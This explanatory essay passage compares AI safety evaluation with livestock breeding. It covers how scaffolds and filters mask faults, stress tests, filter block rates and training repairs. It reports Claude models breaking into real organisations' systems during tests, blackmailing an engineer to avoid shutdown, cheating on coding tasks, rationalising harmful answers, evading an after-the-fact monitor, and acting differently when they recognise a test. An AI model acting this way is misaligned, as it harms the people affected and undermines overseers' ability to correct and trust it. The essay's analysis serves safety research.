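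Much of that drop may come from the test format. The map-reduce scaffold usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions to the workers. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself change measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The average also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. An interaction that large between model and scaffold could change which of two models ranks higher, as a change of farm can change the ranking of sires.

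These scaffolds were general-purpose, so removing them doesn't show what a protective scaffold might hide. Gringras cites Rosser and Foerster, who searched for arrangements of AI agents that behave more safely and reported a 79.4% improvement. A model inside such an arrangement could look far safer than it would alone.

Withdrawing a safeguard from a capable model can be dangerous, just as it would be to withhold caesareans from livestock that depend on them. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that the company adds to released versions. Anthropic later tested its hacking filters on the records of three of the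 incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

The released product was therefore better protected than the model inside it. But the safeguards had not hidden the fault from Anthropic, because its cybersecurity tests already ran without them. Removing a support reveals a weakness only if the test also includes the conditions that trigger it. The company's audits before release missed the problem because no cybersecurity exercise had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

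### Raising the stress

Stress can expose a weakness that a mild test misses. In the shipping task, Baines and colleagues steadily raised the price of the charter's choice above that of the cheapest ship. Models that had practised only on the ambiguous examples kept following the charter as it became more expensive, while those that had seen the 2% of conflicting examples followed it less and less. The relationship between price and choice is in effect a reaction norm, with price as the environment, and the conflicting examples made its slope steeper.

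Anthropic has also run stress tests based on the incidents, using a simulated internet and tasks with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

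Further training is another stress, because it can reward behaviour that an earlier repair discouraged. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught a small OpenAI model to follow rules that included avoiding harm and never cheating on a test. They then rewarded it for breaking one of those rules.

In the experiment on harmful requests, the model with extra rule training gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests halfway through, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two were about equal. In the experiment on cheating, the rule-trained models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but still cheated less than the original on short written tasks. As in the Anthropic experiment, the repair lasted better in simple exchanges than in agentic work.

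As a side effect of the rule training, the models more often wrote reasoning for why the rules did not apply before giving a harmful answer. Khursheed and colleagues found such reasoning before 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's.

### Counting how often safeguards step in

Vets' records of caesareans have a counterpart in the logs of safety filters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a filter checks the model's actions before they take effect. Anthropic calculated what share of actions this filter would have blocked in three of the incidents:

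| Model | Share of actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

The research model's figure was low even though it too had broken into real systems, because its actions looked more like a normal security exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, though the first filter would have blocked most of them.

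Like a caesarean rate, the count depends on more than the underlying need:

share blocked = harmful share × share of harmful actions caught + harmless share × share of harmless actions blocked

Here are two invented models, each with its own filter:

| | Harmful actions | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
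| Model B | 20% | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |

Model B takes twice as many harmful actions as model A, but its filter intervenes about half as often. Developers who want to use intervention counts as evidence about a model also need to check a sample of the actions the filter allowed.

### Repairs that carried over

Some repairs do reach beyond the situations developers trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several for a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of examples, measuring the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

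| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

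Training a model on near-copies of the tests lowered its misbehaviour score on them but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Timed insemination has the same drawback in dairy herds. The advice examples were much less like the tests, yet the model trained on them also did best in a broader audit.

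Their work also suggests why safety can fail to carry over from chat to agentic tasks. Nearly all the Claude 4 models' training in avoiding harm had used chat without tools. Adding tool descriptions to that training substantially reduced agentic misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests. The gap came at least partly from the narrow range of training conditions, much as a breeder can't tell which pigs resist disease on a nucleus farm that has none.

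Later training does not always undo a repair. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using models to be safe and then to be helpful, and most of the safety survived. But across the training methods, safer models were less helpful, with a correlation of about −0.88. Training for both at once gave results on the same trade-off line, even though the data included behaviour that was both safe and helpful. Dairy breeders face a similar conflict between milk yield and fertility.

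Other attempts at general repair have achieved less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. The two models differed on questions close to the documents, but on agentic tests neither differed on average from a model trained on no such documents.

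At Anthropic, by contrast, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with stories about well-behaved AI and documents that explained the company's principles for Claude. The content of the documents may explain the difference. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment can't show how well documents and safety training would work together. Baines and colleagues found that training on documents about rules, without training to follow them, helped only partly. In their larger model, it raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without giving examples.

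After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence against what it is about to do. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely when it trained the newer models, so a patch aimed at it probably doesn't explain the improvement. The company suspects that better training environments were responsible, and it found in an experiment that adding more safety exercises reduced biased reasoning.

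### Where the analogy fails

AI researchers can copy a model exactly and restart it from a saved point, much as if a breeder could rerun a cow's summer without fans. Anthropic reran the incidents this way. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the original record had made it look more careful than it was. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, while Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

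Developers can also keep every old version of a model and go back to one if a new version proves faulty. These stored files let an AI company compare old and new models more easily than pig researchers could compare the genes of 1977 with those of 1998, which required frozen semen. The company could test each model with and without its safeguards to find out whether newer models depend on them more. None of these studies made that full comparison.

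Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity as it works, but so far the results can be hard to interpret. In the Mythos 5 incident, the measurements gave only weak evidence that the model's statements about being in a simulation did not match its internal state.

Scaffolding may also be a legitimate part of the product. No one needs a language model to do arithmetic unaided if it always has a calculator, and a model doesn't suffer from a weakness that its software covers, whereas a hen on rationed feed suffers from hunger. If customers only use the complete system, developers should test that system. The model's own defects matter more when other companies build it into software with different checks, or when it runs without its usual safeguards. Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately.

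Antibiotics can relax natural selection by keeping a chick with poor immunity alive to breed, but patches don't affect which AI models leave descendants in this way. Faults can still pass from one model to the next, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. Removing the visible fault from such data may not stop a model from learning it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models still learned to misbehave after researchers filtered the harmful actions out of AI-generated training examples. The tendency seemed to be spread through the rest of the data.

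Finally, an AI model might behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment, which a hen doesn't do. OpenAI acknowledges in its study of training documents that such training might improve test results by making a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, every model that took a severely harmful action had indicated in its reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake. The models were right, so the test can't show how often they would have done the same to real people.
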